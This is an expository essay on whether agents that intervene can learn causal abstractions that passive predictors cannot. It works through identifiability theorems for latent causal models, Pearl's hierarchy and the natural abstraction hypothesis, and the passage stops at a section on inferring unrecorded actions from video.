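# Whether agents that intervene can learn causal abstractions that passive learners cannot

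## The question and the concepts it needs

A causal abstraction is a high-level causal model. It predicts what happens when someone intervenes on its variables, which summarise many lower-level ones. "Higher interest rates lower house prices" is part of one, and people use it without tracking individual loans. Whether different learners end up with the same abstractions is an old question about people and scientific theories, and a newer one about artificial neural networks. The narrower question here is whether a learner that acts on the world can settle on causal concepts that a mere predictor cannot. Mathematical results about hidden causes seem to suggest that it can, because they show that data from interventions can single out one causal model where observation alone leaves several possible.

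A passive learner trains only on data it had no part in producing. A language model learns this way in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. An intervening agent is a learner whose own actions change the process that generates its data.

### Latent variables and causal graphs

A latent-variable model assumes that hidden quantities Z (the latent variables) produce the observations X through a mixing function g, so that X = g(Z). For a camera, X is the pixels and Z is the positions of the objects in front of it. The learner is given X and has to infer Z. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation.

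A causal graph adds arrows among the variables, from direct causes to their effects, with no loops. Each variable also has a mechanism, a rule that gives the probabilities of its values for any values of its direct causes. Multiplying the mechanisms gives the joint distribution of all the variables.

An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. A single-node intervention replaces exactly one. A perfect intervention removes a variable's dependence on its causes, while a soft intervention changes how the variable depends on them. The notation do(B = 5) stands for the perfect intervention that fixes B at 5.

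### Seeing that B is 5 and making B 5

Suppose two measured quantities, A and B, follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 for A and 2 for B, and a covariance of 1. No hidden factor influences both. The numbers come from an invented dialogue in Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, where a researcher has the data but cannot tell which quantity causes the other.

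He cannot tell because both answers fit. If A causes B, A could have variance 1 and B could equal A plus independent noise of variance 1. B then has variance 2 and the covariance is 1, as required. If B causes A, B could have variance 2 and A could equal half of B plus independent noise of variance 0.5. A then has variance 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the covariance is again 1. Both models produce the same distribution, so no number of further measurements could favour either.

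The recipes come apart when somebody takes hold of one of the variables:

| | If A causes B | If B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| Observe that B is 5 | A has mean 2.5, variance 0.5 | A has mean 2.5, variance 0.5 |
| Set B to 5 | A has mean 0, variance 1 | A has mean 2.5, variance 0.5 |
| Set A to 1 | B has mean 1, variance 1 | B has mean 0, variance 2 |

Conditioning on B = 5, the top row, selects the naturally occurring cases in which B is 5. A tends to be high in those cases whether A causes B or B causes A. Setting B to 5 overrides the mechanism that normally determines B. If A causes B, B then no longer depends on A, and A keeps its usual distribution. If B causes A, setting B to 5 affects A just as a naturally occurring 5 would. One experiment is therefore enough to tell which variable is the cause, provided that the experimenter changes only B. That condition causes more trouble than it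 seems to, as the section on agents' actions will explain.

### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do-notation, sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest is association, P(y | x). Pearl's example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and anyone with the sales records can compute by how much. The second level is intervention, P(y | do(x)), which concerns what would happen if somebody changed x. The highest level, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Answers at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), for example, treats observation as the intervention that changes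 nothing.

The reverse does not hold. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a population in which the levels lead to conflicting conclusions about a drug. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all the resistant patients have hypertension, for which doctors usually prescribe the drug, and it helps resistant patients but harms the rest. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who did not, because doctors mostly gave it to the people it helps. But if officials gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. At the counterfactual level, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken it.

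Bareinboim and colleagues can compute all this because they wrote the mechanisms down themselves. Somebody with only the records could not, and their causal hierarchy theorem generalizes this point. It applies to structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its causes and of background factors outside the model. For a given true model, a level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches the true model at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. The theorem is that collapse almost never happens, in the sense that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has a collapse with probability zero. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this for finitely many variables with finitely many values, though they note that much of the theory carries over to infinite cases.

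The actual world is not a random draw, so a result that holds only "almost always" might fail for it. The step from observation to intervention, the one that matters here, does not need that qualification. Bareinboim and colleagues show that every model has a rival with the same observational distribution but different effects of intervention. If the variables depend on one another, the rival can have a single hidden cause behind all of them, with no variable affecting any other. If the variables are all independent, the rival needs a dependence that does not show in the observational distribution, and Bareinboim and colleagues give an example.

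Suppose that in one model treatment and recovery are two independent coin flips, so the treatment does nothing. In a rival model, two hidden coins determine both. A patient receives treatment when the coins match, and recovers if the first coin shows heads. A patient also recovers if treated while the first coin shows tails and the second heads. Without intervention, patients whose coins differ never receive treatment, so this last rule never applies and the records look exactly like independent coin flips. If everyone receives the treatment regardless of their coins, recovery rises from one half to three quarters in the rival model but stays at one half in the first.

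Using coarser variables does not generally avoid this problem. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) contains a version of the theorem for high-level models whose variables summarise those of a low-level one. Outside a set of measure zero, a high-level model that is consistent with the low-level model at one level of the causal hierarchy is not guaranteed to be consistent with it at a higher level.

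Observational data can still help answer causal questions. Much of the chapter by Bareinboim and colleagues explains how to answer interventional questions from observational data and a partly known causal graph. They also point to methods that recover fragments of the graph itself, on assumptions such as faithfulness (roughly, that independences in the data do not arise because causal effects happen to cancel out). But in each case the analyst has to assume something that the data did not supply. Learners also bring assumptions, through their architecture and their preference for simple models, so two learners with the same preference may well pick the same model even when the data fit many.

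### Equivalence classes and identifiability

An equivalence class is the set of models that fit the available data equally well, so it depends on the data as well as the models. For example, "A causes B" and "B causes A" are in the same class when the data are observational, but adding a run with B set to 5 separates them. A property is identifiable when all the models that fit the data agree on it, up to stated harmless changes such as relabelling or rescaling.

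With latent variables the class can be much larger, because the models may differ in what the variables are as well as in the arrows between them. For example, one model of pictures of two balls on a straight track might use the position of each ball as its latent variables, while another uses the midpoint between the balls and the distance between them. Both can generate every picture with the right frequency. Pushing one ball while the other stays still changes one variable in the first model and both variables in the second. Knowing that the push was a single-node intervention is therefore a reason to prefer the first model, and the identifiability theorems for latent variables formalize this kind of reasoning.

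Those theorems define success fairly generously. Varıcı and colleagues call recovery of the latent variables perfect if each recovered variable is a smooth, reversible function of exactly one true variable. A learner may list the balls in the other order or measure their positions on an unevenly stretched ruler, but it may not combine several true variables into one. The same paper distinguishes identifiability, which means that only one model fits, from achievability, which means having an algorithm that finds it. Proving identifiability doesn't show that a given training procedure will reach that model.

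### Two contrasts that are easy to confuse

Data are interventional if somebody altered a mechanism in the process that generated them, and observational if nobody did. The learner need not be the one who altered it. A student who reads the results of a randomised drug trial receives interventional data without producing any. An astronomer who decides where to point a telescope influences what gets recorded, but the data are still observational because pointing the telescope doesn't alter the stars.

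The literature often confuses the way a learner learns with the kind of data it learns from. In a table of the three levels, Bareinboim and colleagues put supervised and unsupervised learning (fitting a model to a fixed body of data) beside association, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) beside intervention. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also lists supervised and unsupervised learning at the first level. This is reasonable as a description of the data these methods usually get, but misleading as a classification of learners, because a supervised learner can train on the records of a randomised trial. The argument below gets much of its plausibility from the same confusion.

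### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If agents that intervene can learn abstractions that passive learners cannot, this could threaten the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed. It holds that complicated systems have small high-level summaries, and that many different cognitive systems learn to use the same ones. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, who explain and critique this work at length, illustrate the reasoning with a mouse that flees from a cat. The movements of the cat's individual hairs are lost in noise before they could matter to the mouse, but the cat's position and direction would matter to almost any creature with almost any goal. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) cite as evidence that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that researchers can graft parts of one neural network onto another.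 They concede that two agents can agree on every prediction about what they observe and still use different latent variables, but they give a condition under which one agent's latent must be a function of the other's. Jenner, Lang and Chan think the evidence from neural networks is mixed, and they state the hypothesis in a form that is easier to defend, in which most systems learn subsets of one common stock of abstractions. An agent that knows more than a predictor would contradict this version only if the variables they use conflict.

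### The argument in five steps

1. Observation leaves many latent models standing. Different hidden variables, with different arrows between them, can generate the same observational distribution.
2. Interventions remove most of these models. With enough interventions of the right kind, those that remain differ only by relabelling and rescaling.
3. Agents obtain interventional data and predictors do not.
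4. Claims of convergence concern the features on which the models left standing by observation differ.
5. So agents and predictors need not converge on the same abstractions.

The conclusion is "need not" rather than "will not" because the stronger claim would require showing that, where the data don't pick out a single model, the learners' own preferences don't lead them to the same one either. The example of A and B shows why the fourth premise is needed. The two models have the same variables but differ in an arrow, so if the natural abstraction hypothesis is only about which variables a learner uses, that difference is not evidence against it. The example of the two balls supports the argument better because the variables themselves differ.

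The first two premises are mathematical, and the next section sets out the theorems behind them. The third matters most to the argument and takes three sections, which cover whether a learner must produce interventional data or can simply receive them, whether the actions of real agents resemble the interventions in the theorems, and whether pretraining data are observational at all. Even an agent with the right data might not form the right model, so a further section covers what an agent's competence implies about its causal model. The section on natural latents addresses the fourth premise and covers which features can be unique without any intervention. The experiments that compare the internal representations of predictors and agents provide direct evidence about the conclusion.

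## What observation leaves open and what interventions settle

The argument starts from the claim that many latent models fit the same observations, which is a theorem if the mixing function can be anything. An example with percentiles shows why. Suppose we replace each person's height in a large population with its percentile, and each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The two percentiles are independent, because knowing how tall someone is doesn't help predict how heavy they are compared with others of the same height. Together they also determine the original height and weight, so we can treat them as independent latent variables and the conversion back to height and weight as the mixing function. But we could also start from weight and take the percentile of height among people who weigh the same, which gives a different pair of independent latents for the same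 data.

If the true latents are independent, we can convert each one to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate the resulting cloud of points by some angle, and convert the coordinates back. A cloud of independent standard normals is round, so rotating it leaves its distribution unchanged, and the new latents have exactly the same distribution as the old ones. Yet each new latent is a blend of several old ones, and every angle gives a different blend. Hyvärinen and Pajunen used constructions of this kind in 1999 to show that independence does not single out the latents when the mixing may be nonlinear. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result about disentanglement, the attempt to learn a representation in which each coordinate tracks one factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or position. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja,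 Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) cites both results for the conclusion that nobody can provably recover the latents of an arbitrary process.

These results concern latents that do not influence one another. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that arrows between the latents add a further ambiguity. Suppose that Z1 causes Z2 and that Z2 equals Z1 plus noise. Moving the addition into the mixing function gives another model that fits the same observations, whose latents are Z1 and the noise, with no arrow between them. The same move works for any structural causal model, since each variable is a function of its causes and its own noise term.

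### Where passive data are enough

The impossibility proofs need a very flexible mixing function, which some assumptions rule out. Suppose the mixing is linear and two independent latents are uniform between −1 and 1, so the points (Z1, Z2) fill a square. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand tip the second coordinate must be 0, while in the middle it can be anything from about −1.41 to 1.41. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, and a learner that looks for independent ones can reject them. Converting the latents to normal variables before the rotation and back afterwards would keep them independent, but that conversion isn't linear. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, credit Comon (1994) with the general result that linear mixtures of independent non-Gaussian latents determine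 those latents up to order and scale. This is known as linear independent component analysis. It excludes Gaussian latents because, when scaled to equal variance, they stay independent under any rotation.

Ahuja and colleagues extend this to some latents that depend on one another. If the mixing is polynomial, it's enough that the range of values each latent can take stays the same whatever values the others take, as in the square. They call this independent support. Some combinations within that range can still be much more common than others. The extension doesn't help with Gaussian latents, because their possible values cover the whole plane before and after any rotation.

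Independence is a strong assumption for causal variables. Squires and colleagues give the example of a sink and a mirror, which tend to appear in the same pictures although they are separate objects. Data from varied environments allow a weaker assumption. Ahuja and colleagues list a result by Khemakhem and colleagues in which the latents only have to be independent given some recorded context, and the mixing may be nonlinear. If the context changes the latents' distribution in enough ways, the data again determine the latents up to order and scale, without any intervention. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention climate and time as contexts that could supply this variation, but add that such data need not be useful if the environments can differ arbitrarily. The learner therefore has to know, or assume, that something stays the same across environments.

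Other exceptions come from the structure of the measurements. In a questionnaire, for example, each personality trait might have at least two questions that measure it and nothing else. According to the survey of earlier results by Squires and colleagues, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved that such observational data determine the whole latent model, including the arrows, if all relationships are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian. For discrete latents, Kivva and colleagues (2021) assume only that no two latents affect the same set of measured variables. They recover the graph up to Markov equivalence, which leaves the direction of some arrows undetermined.

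So the first premise is true of learners that put no restriction on the mixing or the latents, but it can fail for learners that do. How much this weakens the argument depends on the restriction. Linear mixing is implausible for pixels, and so is the questionnaire structure, since most pixels can show any of several objects. But architectures and training methods also impose restrictions, often as a side effect, and nobody has shown that these never make the premise fail.

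### Rotated latents and one intervention

The simplest case that defeats passive learning is also the easiest one in which to see an intervention at work. Let Z1 and Z2 be independent standard normal variables, and let somebody propose a rival model with latents rotated by an angle θ:

W1 = cos θ · Z1 − sin θ · Z2

W2 = sin θ · Z1 + cos θ · Z2

W1 and W2 are also independent standard normals, so the rival model has no arrow between them either, and it fits the observations perfectly once its mixing function undoes the rotation.

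Suppose an intervention raises the variance of Z1 from 1 to 4 and leaves Z2 alone. At 45 degrees, the covariance matrix of the rotated latents W1 and W2 changes from [[1, 0], [0, 1]] to [[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]]. Both variances have changed, but in a model with no arrows, an intervention on one latent leaves the other's variance at 1. No single-node intervention on the rotated latents can therefore produce the new data, so anyone who knows that the intervention changed only one latent can rule out the rotated model.

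The same reasoning covers the other angles. After the intervention, W1 has variance 1 + 3cos²θ and W2 has variance 1 + 3sin²θ. One of these must equal 1, so either cos θ or sin θ must be 0. That leaves rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the axes or flip their signs.

This does not yet identify the model, because rotations aren't the only alternatives. Another model has the sheared latents W1 = Z1 and W2 = Z1 + Z2, where W1 causes W2 and W2 equals W1 plus noise of variance 1. Raising the variance of Z1 is a single-node intervention in this model too, because it changes the distribution of W1 but not the rule for W2. An intervention on Z2 is also needed. The table gives the covariance matrices for all three models.

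| Latents | Unaltered | Variance of Z1 raised to 4 | Variance of Z2 raised to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (Z1, Z2) | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[4, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1, 0], [0, 4]] |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]] | [[2.5, −1.5], [−1.5, 2.5]] |
| Sheared (Z1, Z1 + Z2) | [[1, 1], [1, 2]] | [[4, 4], [4, 5]] | [[1, 1], [1, 5]] |

In the sheared model, the second intervention leaves W1 unchanged, so it must be an intervention on W2. A perfect intervention would stop W2 from depending on W1 and make their covariance 0, but the covariance is still 1. Two perfect interventions, one on each latent, therefore rule out the sheared model, while one intervention on Z1 does not. Squires and colleagues give the reverse example, in which the true model has an arrow and the rival has none. Both models imply the same covariances in the unaltered data and after an intervention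 on the variable at the tail of the arrow.

### From blends to single variables

Rotations and shears are affine maps, which multiply the latents by a matrix and add a constant. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, in one broad class of processes, observation leaves no ambiguity beyond an affine map. They assume that the mixing function is a polynomial that never sends two settings of the latents to the same observation, that the learner's decoder is a polynomial of the same degree, and that the latents vary in every direction. The learner's latents then equal Az + c, where z is the true latents, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant.

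The proof compares polynomial degrees. Suppose there is one latent z and the mixing is quadratic. The observations are quadratic in both z and the learner's latent ẑ, so neither ẑ nor its square can contain a power of z above the second. If ẑ contained z², its square would contain z⁴, so ẑ must be linear in z. With more latents, the theorem requires at least as many measured quantities as the polynomial has terms. Ten latents with cubic mixing require 286, and images have more pixels than that.

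Ahuja and colleagues use do-interventions, which hold one latent at a constant value, to get from affine blends to single variables. The argument depends only on which values are possible, not on how probable they are. If Z1 is held at 2 in the rotation example, the points lie on a vertical line. In the model rotated by 45 degrees, W1 = (2 − Z2)/√2 and W2 = (2 + Z2)/√2, so both still vary. This model therefore fails the learner's requirement that one of its latents stay constant throughout the interventional data.

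The result about affine maps implies that each learned latent is a weighted sum of the true latents plus a constant. If a learned latent stays constant while Z1 is held constant and the other true latents vary freely, its weights on the others must be 0, so it equals Z1 up to shift and scale. The learner doesn't need to know which latent was held constant or at what value. One such intervention on each latent is enough to recover them all, regardless of their causal graph or distribution. When the mixing is smooth but not polynomial, one intervention per latent is no longer enough. Ahuja and colleagues get approximate recovery in this case by using many interventions that hold the same latent at different values.

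Their theorem also covers a case without intervention, in which the other latents follow the distribution they have in the unaltered data when the chosen latent happens to take the fixed value. Ahuja and colleagues' example is a subset of ordinary images that all have the same background colour. Sorting photographs by background therefore satisfies the conditions of the proof as well as painting the backdrop does. This weakens the second premise somewhat, because it means that intervention isn't essential for recovering the variables. However, the theorem doesn't cover the arrows, and sorting doesn't reveal them without further assumptions, such as those of Cai and colleagues. With A and B in the previous section, picking out the cases where B is 5 gave the same result whichever variable was the cause. Sorting is also hard for a learner that cannot yet tell the background from everything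 else.

### How many interventions the arrows need

Fewer interventions are enough when the causal variables are observed directly. One was enough for A and B. For d observed variables, Squires and colleagues cite a proof by Eberhardt and colleagues (2005) that d − 1 interventions are needed in the worst case. When d latent variables influence one another linearly and are hidden behind a linear mixing function, Squires and colleagues show that the worst case requires d interventions, in addition to data collected without intervention. One perfect intervention on each latent is always enough to recover the latents, up to order and scale, and the arrows between them. If even one latent is not intervened on, there are cases in which different models fit all the data.

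The method compares precision matrices, the inverses of covariance matrices. If the learner in the rotation example observed Z1 and Z2 directly, the precision matrix would change from [[1, 0], [0, 1]] to [[0.25, 0], [0, 1]] when the variance of Z1 rose to 4. The difference between these matrices has one nonzero entry, which belongs to Z1. Linear mixing spreads that entry over the whole matrix, but the difference still has rank 1, so every row is a multiple of a single row. That row gives the combination of measurements that equals Z1, up to scale. For a latent that has causes of its own, the difference has rank 2, and the method has to work through the latents in causal order.

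Squires and colleagues give the example of a cell whose internal state is the latent variables, where each intervention exposes the cell to a different small molecule. For the theorem to apply, each molecule must completely disrupt exactly one mechanism. Squires and colleagues don't expect all molecules to be this selective, and suggest filtering out those that aren't. An agent acting in a kitchen or on a website usually cannot filter its actions this way. A later section covers whether its actions satisfy the assumptions.

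Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the assumption of linearity. In their theorems the mechanisms can take any form, and the mixing function only has to be smooth and have a smooth inverse. The learner knows which dataset each observation comes from, but not which latent the intervention changed. The central step of the proof is a ratio of densities, which the rotation example illustrates. If an intervention shifts the mean of Z1 from 0 to 1 and leaves its variance at 1, the ratio of the new density of the observations to the old one is exp(Z1 − ½). This depends on Z1 alone, because the factors for Z2 and the mixing function are the same in both datasets and cancel. A learner that can estimate the two densities can therefore draw the contour lines of Z1 in the space of images without knowing the mixing function.

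In this setting, shifting the mean works better than raising the variance. If the variance rises from 1 to 4, the ratio of the new density to the old is ½exp(3Z1²/8), which is the same for Z1 = 2 and Z1 = −2. The theorems exclude such interventions by requiring the ratio to either always rise or always fall as the intervened variable increases.

For two latents, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that unaltered data and one perfect intervention on each latent are enough, given two further assumptions. The first is faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that happen to cancel. The second is a genericity condition, which rules out an unlikely coincidence between the original mechanisms and the altered ones. With that coincidence, a learner that doesn't know the targets could mistake the dataset in which Z1 changed for the one in which Z2 changed, and invent latents that fit the mistake.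 For more than two latents, the learner must know how many latents there are. It also needs two datasets for each latent, from two different perfect interventions, and must know which datasets belong together. It can then do without unaltered data.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also tried the two-latent case on simulated data from 50 different processes. They fitted some models with the right graph and targets and others with the wrong ones. In most cases the right model gave the highest likelihood to held-out data, and only the right model recovered the latents. The simulations had two observed quantities and linear Gaussian mechanisms, so they are more a check on the theorem than evidence that the method would work on images.

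### What no intervention can settle

Even the best of these results leaves undetermined the order of the latents and the (possibly nonlinear) scale of each. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that further interventions cannot resolve this ambiguity. Suppose one learner records a ball's position in centimetres and another records the cube of that number. Holding the ball at 8 centimetres is the same act as holding the cube at 512. More generally, any intervention in one of the equivalent models can be matched by an intervention on only the corresponding variables of the other that produces the same observations. No experiment could therefore distinguish the models, so interventional data cannot narrow this equivalence class any further.

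A causal representation of this kind is therefore not enough to predict, in the original units, what happens when somebody sets a variable to a given value. But some causal quantities are the same in all the equivalent models. One is the strength of an arrow, which von Kügelgen and colleagues measure by how far the joint distribution would change if the effect received an independent copy of the cause in place of the cause itself. The remaining ambiguity does not matter for the question of convergence, because two learners that differ only in whether they use a position or its cube have the same concept by any reasonable standard.

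### Soft interventions

Most of these theorems assume perfect interventions, and the sheared model shows how identification can fail without them. When the variance of Z2 rises to 4, W2 still equals W1 plus noise, but the variance of that noise rises from 1 to 4. This is a soft intervention on W2 alone. A learner that must allow for soft interventions therefore cannot reject the sheared model, whose second latent is a blend of both true ones. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make the general point with the rival model whose latents are the noise terms. An intervention that changes only the noise in one mechanism is a single-node intervention in both the true model and this rival.

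Squires and colleagues get further in the linear case by excluding soft interventions that change only the amount of noise. One soft intervention of any other kind on each latent then reveals which latents are upstream of which, but not which arrows are direct. If Z3 affects Z2 and Z2 affects Z1, the learner cannot tell whether Z3 also affects Z1 directly. Ahuja and colleagues prove, for polynomial mixing, that the learned latents are blends of only a few true ones if the soft intervention makes the range of the altered variable independent of its causes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues leave open how much mixing remains after soft interventions in the nonparametric case.

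### Interventions that hit several variables at once

All the results that recover every latent require intervening on each latent separately. Suppose instead that the only available intervention on Z1 and Z2 raises both variances to 4. The covariance matrix becomes [[4, 0], [0, 4]], which is unchanged by a rotation of any angle. The cloud of points is larger but still round, so no amount of such data would reveal where the axes lie.

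In *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025) ask what a learner can find out from pairs of observations, one from before and one from after an intervention that the learner did not choose and cannot see. An example is a pair of photographs of a table, taken before and after somebody bumps into it. The latents first take their values from a causal model. A target is then drawn at random from a fixed collection of subsets of the latents. A perfect intervention cuts every latent in the target off from its causes and gives it a fresh value. The latents downstream respond through their usual mechanisms, with the same noise as before, and all the others keep their exact values. In one of the paper's illustrations, the possible targets are {3}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}, so neither latent 4 nor latent 5 is ever the only target.

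Pairs like these are more informative than the interventional data of the earlier theorems in that they show how a particular case changed, whereas separate datasets from before and after an intervention show only how the distribution changed. Pairs belong to the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, since the second picture shows what the first would have been under the intervention. They are less informative in that the different kinds of intervention are mixed together without labels, while with interventional data the learner knows which observations come from the same kind. Li and colleagues consider labelled datasets more practical for biology, where an experimenter knows the settings of the experiment. They think pairs are better suited to systems that change over time, in which something may intervene at any step.

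Brehmer and colleagues proved in 2022 that a learner can recover all the latents and arrows from pairs of this kind, up to order and rescaling. The proof assumes that the learner knows the number of latents and that every latent is sometimes the only target of an intervention. Li and colleagues call the second assumption highly restrictive for many systems and drop both.

Without these assumptions, more than one model fits the data, since one can always add a dummy latent that never affects an observation. Li and colleagues therefore order the possible models by how fine-grained they are and look for what all the models that fit the data have in common. They write θ ⪯ θ′ when θ is an abstraction of θ′, meaning that θ comes from grouping variables and simplifying arrows in θ′. The true model is identifiable up to the abstraction θ if θ ⪯ θ′ for every model θ′ that produces the same distribution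 of pairs. Like a greatest common divisor, θ is the most detailed model contained in all the candidates.

Suppose a dial drives two pointers, and every intervention either turns the dial or resets both pointers together. Resetting the pointers leaves the dial unchanged, which lets a learner identify the dial. Turning the dial moves the pointers. But in a case as symmetrical as the rotation example, these interventions don't distinguish one pointer from the other. The data support a model with two nodes, the dial and the pair of pointers, and an arrow from the first to the second. They don't determine what the separate pointers are or whether one also drives the other. If some interventions reset only one pointer, the learner may be able to separate the pair into two variables.

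Earlier researchers either asked whether a learner can recover one particular latent model in full, or grouped the latents into blocks without asking about the arrows between the blocks. Li and colleagues treat variables and arrows together. Their criterion takes the true causal graph and the collection of possible intervention targets, and returns the abstraction that the data identify. The result depends on the strong assumptions that interventions are perfect, the mixing function is invertible, and the learner has unlimited samples. Someone who knows the true graph can use the criterion to work out what the learner could find, but the learner doesn't know the graph and so can't apply the criterion directly.

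The restriction to a coarse model can come from how the system works rather than from the interventions. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) starts from low-level variables that determine a set of high-level factors, which in turn determine other low-level variables. If the mechanisms were known, the model over the factors alone would be a valid causal abstraction of the low-level model. The paper also gives assumptions under which a learner who does not know the mechanisms can recover the factors, and then the full high-level model, up to simple changes of description. In the theorem by Li and colleagues, the coarseness comes instead from which interventions are possible, and the system may have any amount of finer structure.

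The next table lists the results. "Order and scale" means that the learner may list the latents in a different order and measure them in different units, while "rescaling" allows any smooth, reversible stretching.

| Data | Main assumptions | What stays undetermined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Independent latents, any smooth mixing | Which of infinitely many blends are the true latents | Hyvärinen and Pajunen; Locatello and colleagues |
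| Observational | Independent non-Gaussian latents, linear mixing | Order and scale | Comon |
| Observational, with recorded context | Latents independent given the context, smooth mixing | Order and scale | Khemakhem and colleagues |
| Observational | Polynomial mixing | An affine map of all the latents | Ahuja and colleagues |
| Observational, and a do-intervention on each latent | Polynomial mixing | Order, shift and scale; the arrows are not part of the result | Ahuja and colleagues |
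| Observational, and a perfect intervention on each latent | Linear mechanisms and mixing | Order and scale | Squires and colleagues |
| Observational, and a soft intervention on each latent | The same, and no intervention that changes only the noise | Which upstream latents have a direct effect | Squires and colleagues |
| Observational, and a perfect intervention on each of two latents | Smooth mixing, faithfulness, no coincidental match between mechanisms | Order and rescaling | von Kügelgen and colleagues |
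| Two perfect interventions on each latent, in known pairs | Smooth mixing, faithfulness, known number of latents | Order and rescaling | von Kügelgen and colleagues |
| Before-and-after pairs, with each latent sometimes the only target | Perfect interventions, known number of latents | Order and rescaling | Brehmer and colleagues |
| Before-and-after pairs, with any subsets as targets | Perfect interventions, invertible mixing | All detail below an abstraction that depends on the targets | Li and colleagues |

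The second premise, that interventions remove most of the rival models, is therefore correct for the kinds of intervention specified in the theorems, regardless of who carries them out. Other kinds remove rival models to varying degrees. The available interventions determine how detailed a causal model the data can single out. With an intervention on every latent, the model is as detailed as the system itself, but when interventions always affect the same groups of latents together, it can be as coarse as those groups.

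Suppose two learners study the same system, and one has data from every intervention the other has, plus some more. The extra data can only remove models from the equivalence class, and the remaining models still agree on everything that all the models agreed on before. The learner with more data can therefore identify more, but nothing it identifies contradicts what the other has identified. If each learner has interventions the other lacks, they may identify different parts of the system, but those parts are still compatible because both are abstractions of the same true model. This kind of difference fits the weaker version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which learners use different subsets of a common set of abstractions.

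Two learners that each represent two latents can still use different axes. When the data are consistent with every pair of axes, a learner's architecture or its bias toward simple models determines which pair it uses. A passive learner may therefore represent two balls by their midpoint and the distance between them, while an agent that can push each ball separately has reason to represent their two positions. An agent that can only move both balls together has no such reason, and its axes may be as arbitrary as the passive learner's.

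## Producing interventional data and receiving them

A spectator who receives recordings of an agent pushing the two balls separately, with notes on which ball the agent pushed each time, has as much reason as the agent to represent the two balls' positions. An equivalence class depends on which models the learner considers and on the distributions in the data, one for each regime (the process either unaltered or under a particular action). Two learners with the same class of models and the same labelled data therefore face the same equivalence class, even if only one of them carried out the interventions.

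Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, lists sources from which a predictor can learn how a system would respond to other actions, including data that record the actions, causal assumptions, and built-in structure such as separate objects. A learner could have any of these without acting. So if acting helps, it must give the learner something that a spectator lacks.

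One such thing is the label that records which variable was set. In the earlier example of A and B, suppose that A causes B, and that in half of all cases an experimenter overrides B with a random draw from B's usual distribution. A and B are then independent in those cases and have their usual covariance in the rest. If instead B causes A and the experimenter overrides A in the same way, the pooled data have the same distribution. A spectator who sees only the pairs of values therefore cannot tell which variable is the cause, even if the cases with interventions are marked. The experimenter can tell because she knows which variable she set, and the spectator could tell too if the data included a column with that information.

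### Does disentanglement require interaction?

*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) seems to make a much stronger claim for acting. It starts from a definition by Higgins and colleagues (2018), which describes the structure of a world by its symmetries. These are reversible transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the others alone. For example, moving an object sideways doesn't change its height.

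The definition has two parts. First, every symmetry g must have a counterpart that acts on the representation. If f(w) represents the world state w, then f(g·w) = g·f(w), so transforming the world and then representing it gives the same result as representing it and then transforming the representation. Second, the representation must split into parts, each changed by only one kind of symmetry.

They argue that still images cannot determine how the symmetries act. Suppose an object can be red, green or blue, and a "step along the hue axis" changes its colour. In one world the steps go from red to green to blue and back to red, and in another they go the opposite way. Both worlds can produce the same set of still images, but a representation with the right rule for one has the wrong rule for the other. Their formula gives at least five rival worlds for this case, which seems too many because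 it counts (red, green, blue) and (green, blue, red) separately although they describe the same cycle. There is only one rival cycle, which is enough for the theorem.

The proof is sound on this point, but the paper uses "interaction" in an unusual sense. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues define it as training on transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action and the next observation. Recorded transitions meet this definition. Their own world was a disc that moves up, down, left and right on a plane whose opposite edges connect. They generated a dataset of transitions and then trained their network on it, so the network was a passive learner.

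The experiments also make it less clear that interaction separates the variables. A network that saw only still images found the disc's two coordinates, up to scale, and lacked only the effects of the four actions. A second network was trained to learn the coordinates and effects together from transitions. It separated the coordinates only when its architecture reserved a separate part of the representation for each direction of movement. Without that restriction, it still learned what the actions do but mixed the two coordinates.

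### Actions that nobody recorded

Labelled transitions are much scarcer than video. The internet holds many recordings of people playing games or using computers, but few include the buttons pressed. In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Schur (2026) asks when an observer can infer the missing actions. Schur gives the example of a video in which a television occasionally changes channel. The set may be faulty, or someone off-screen may have a remote control.

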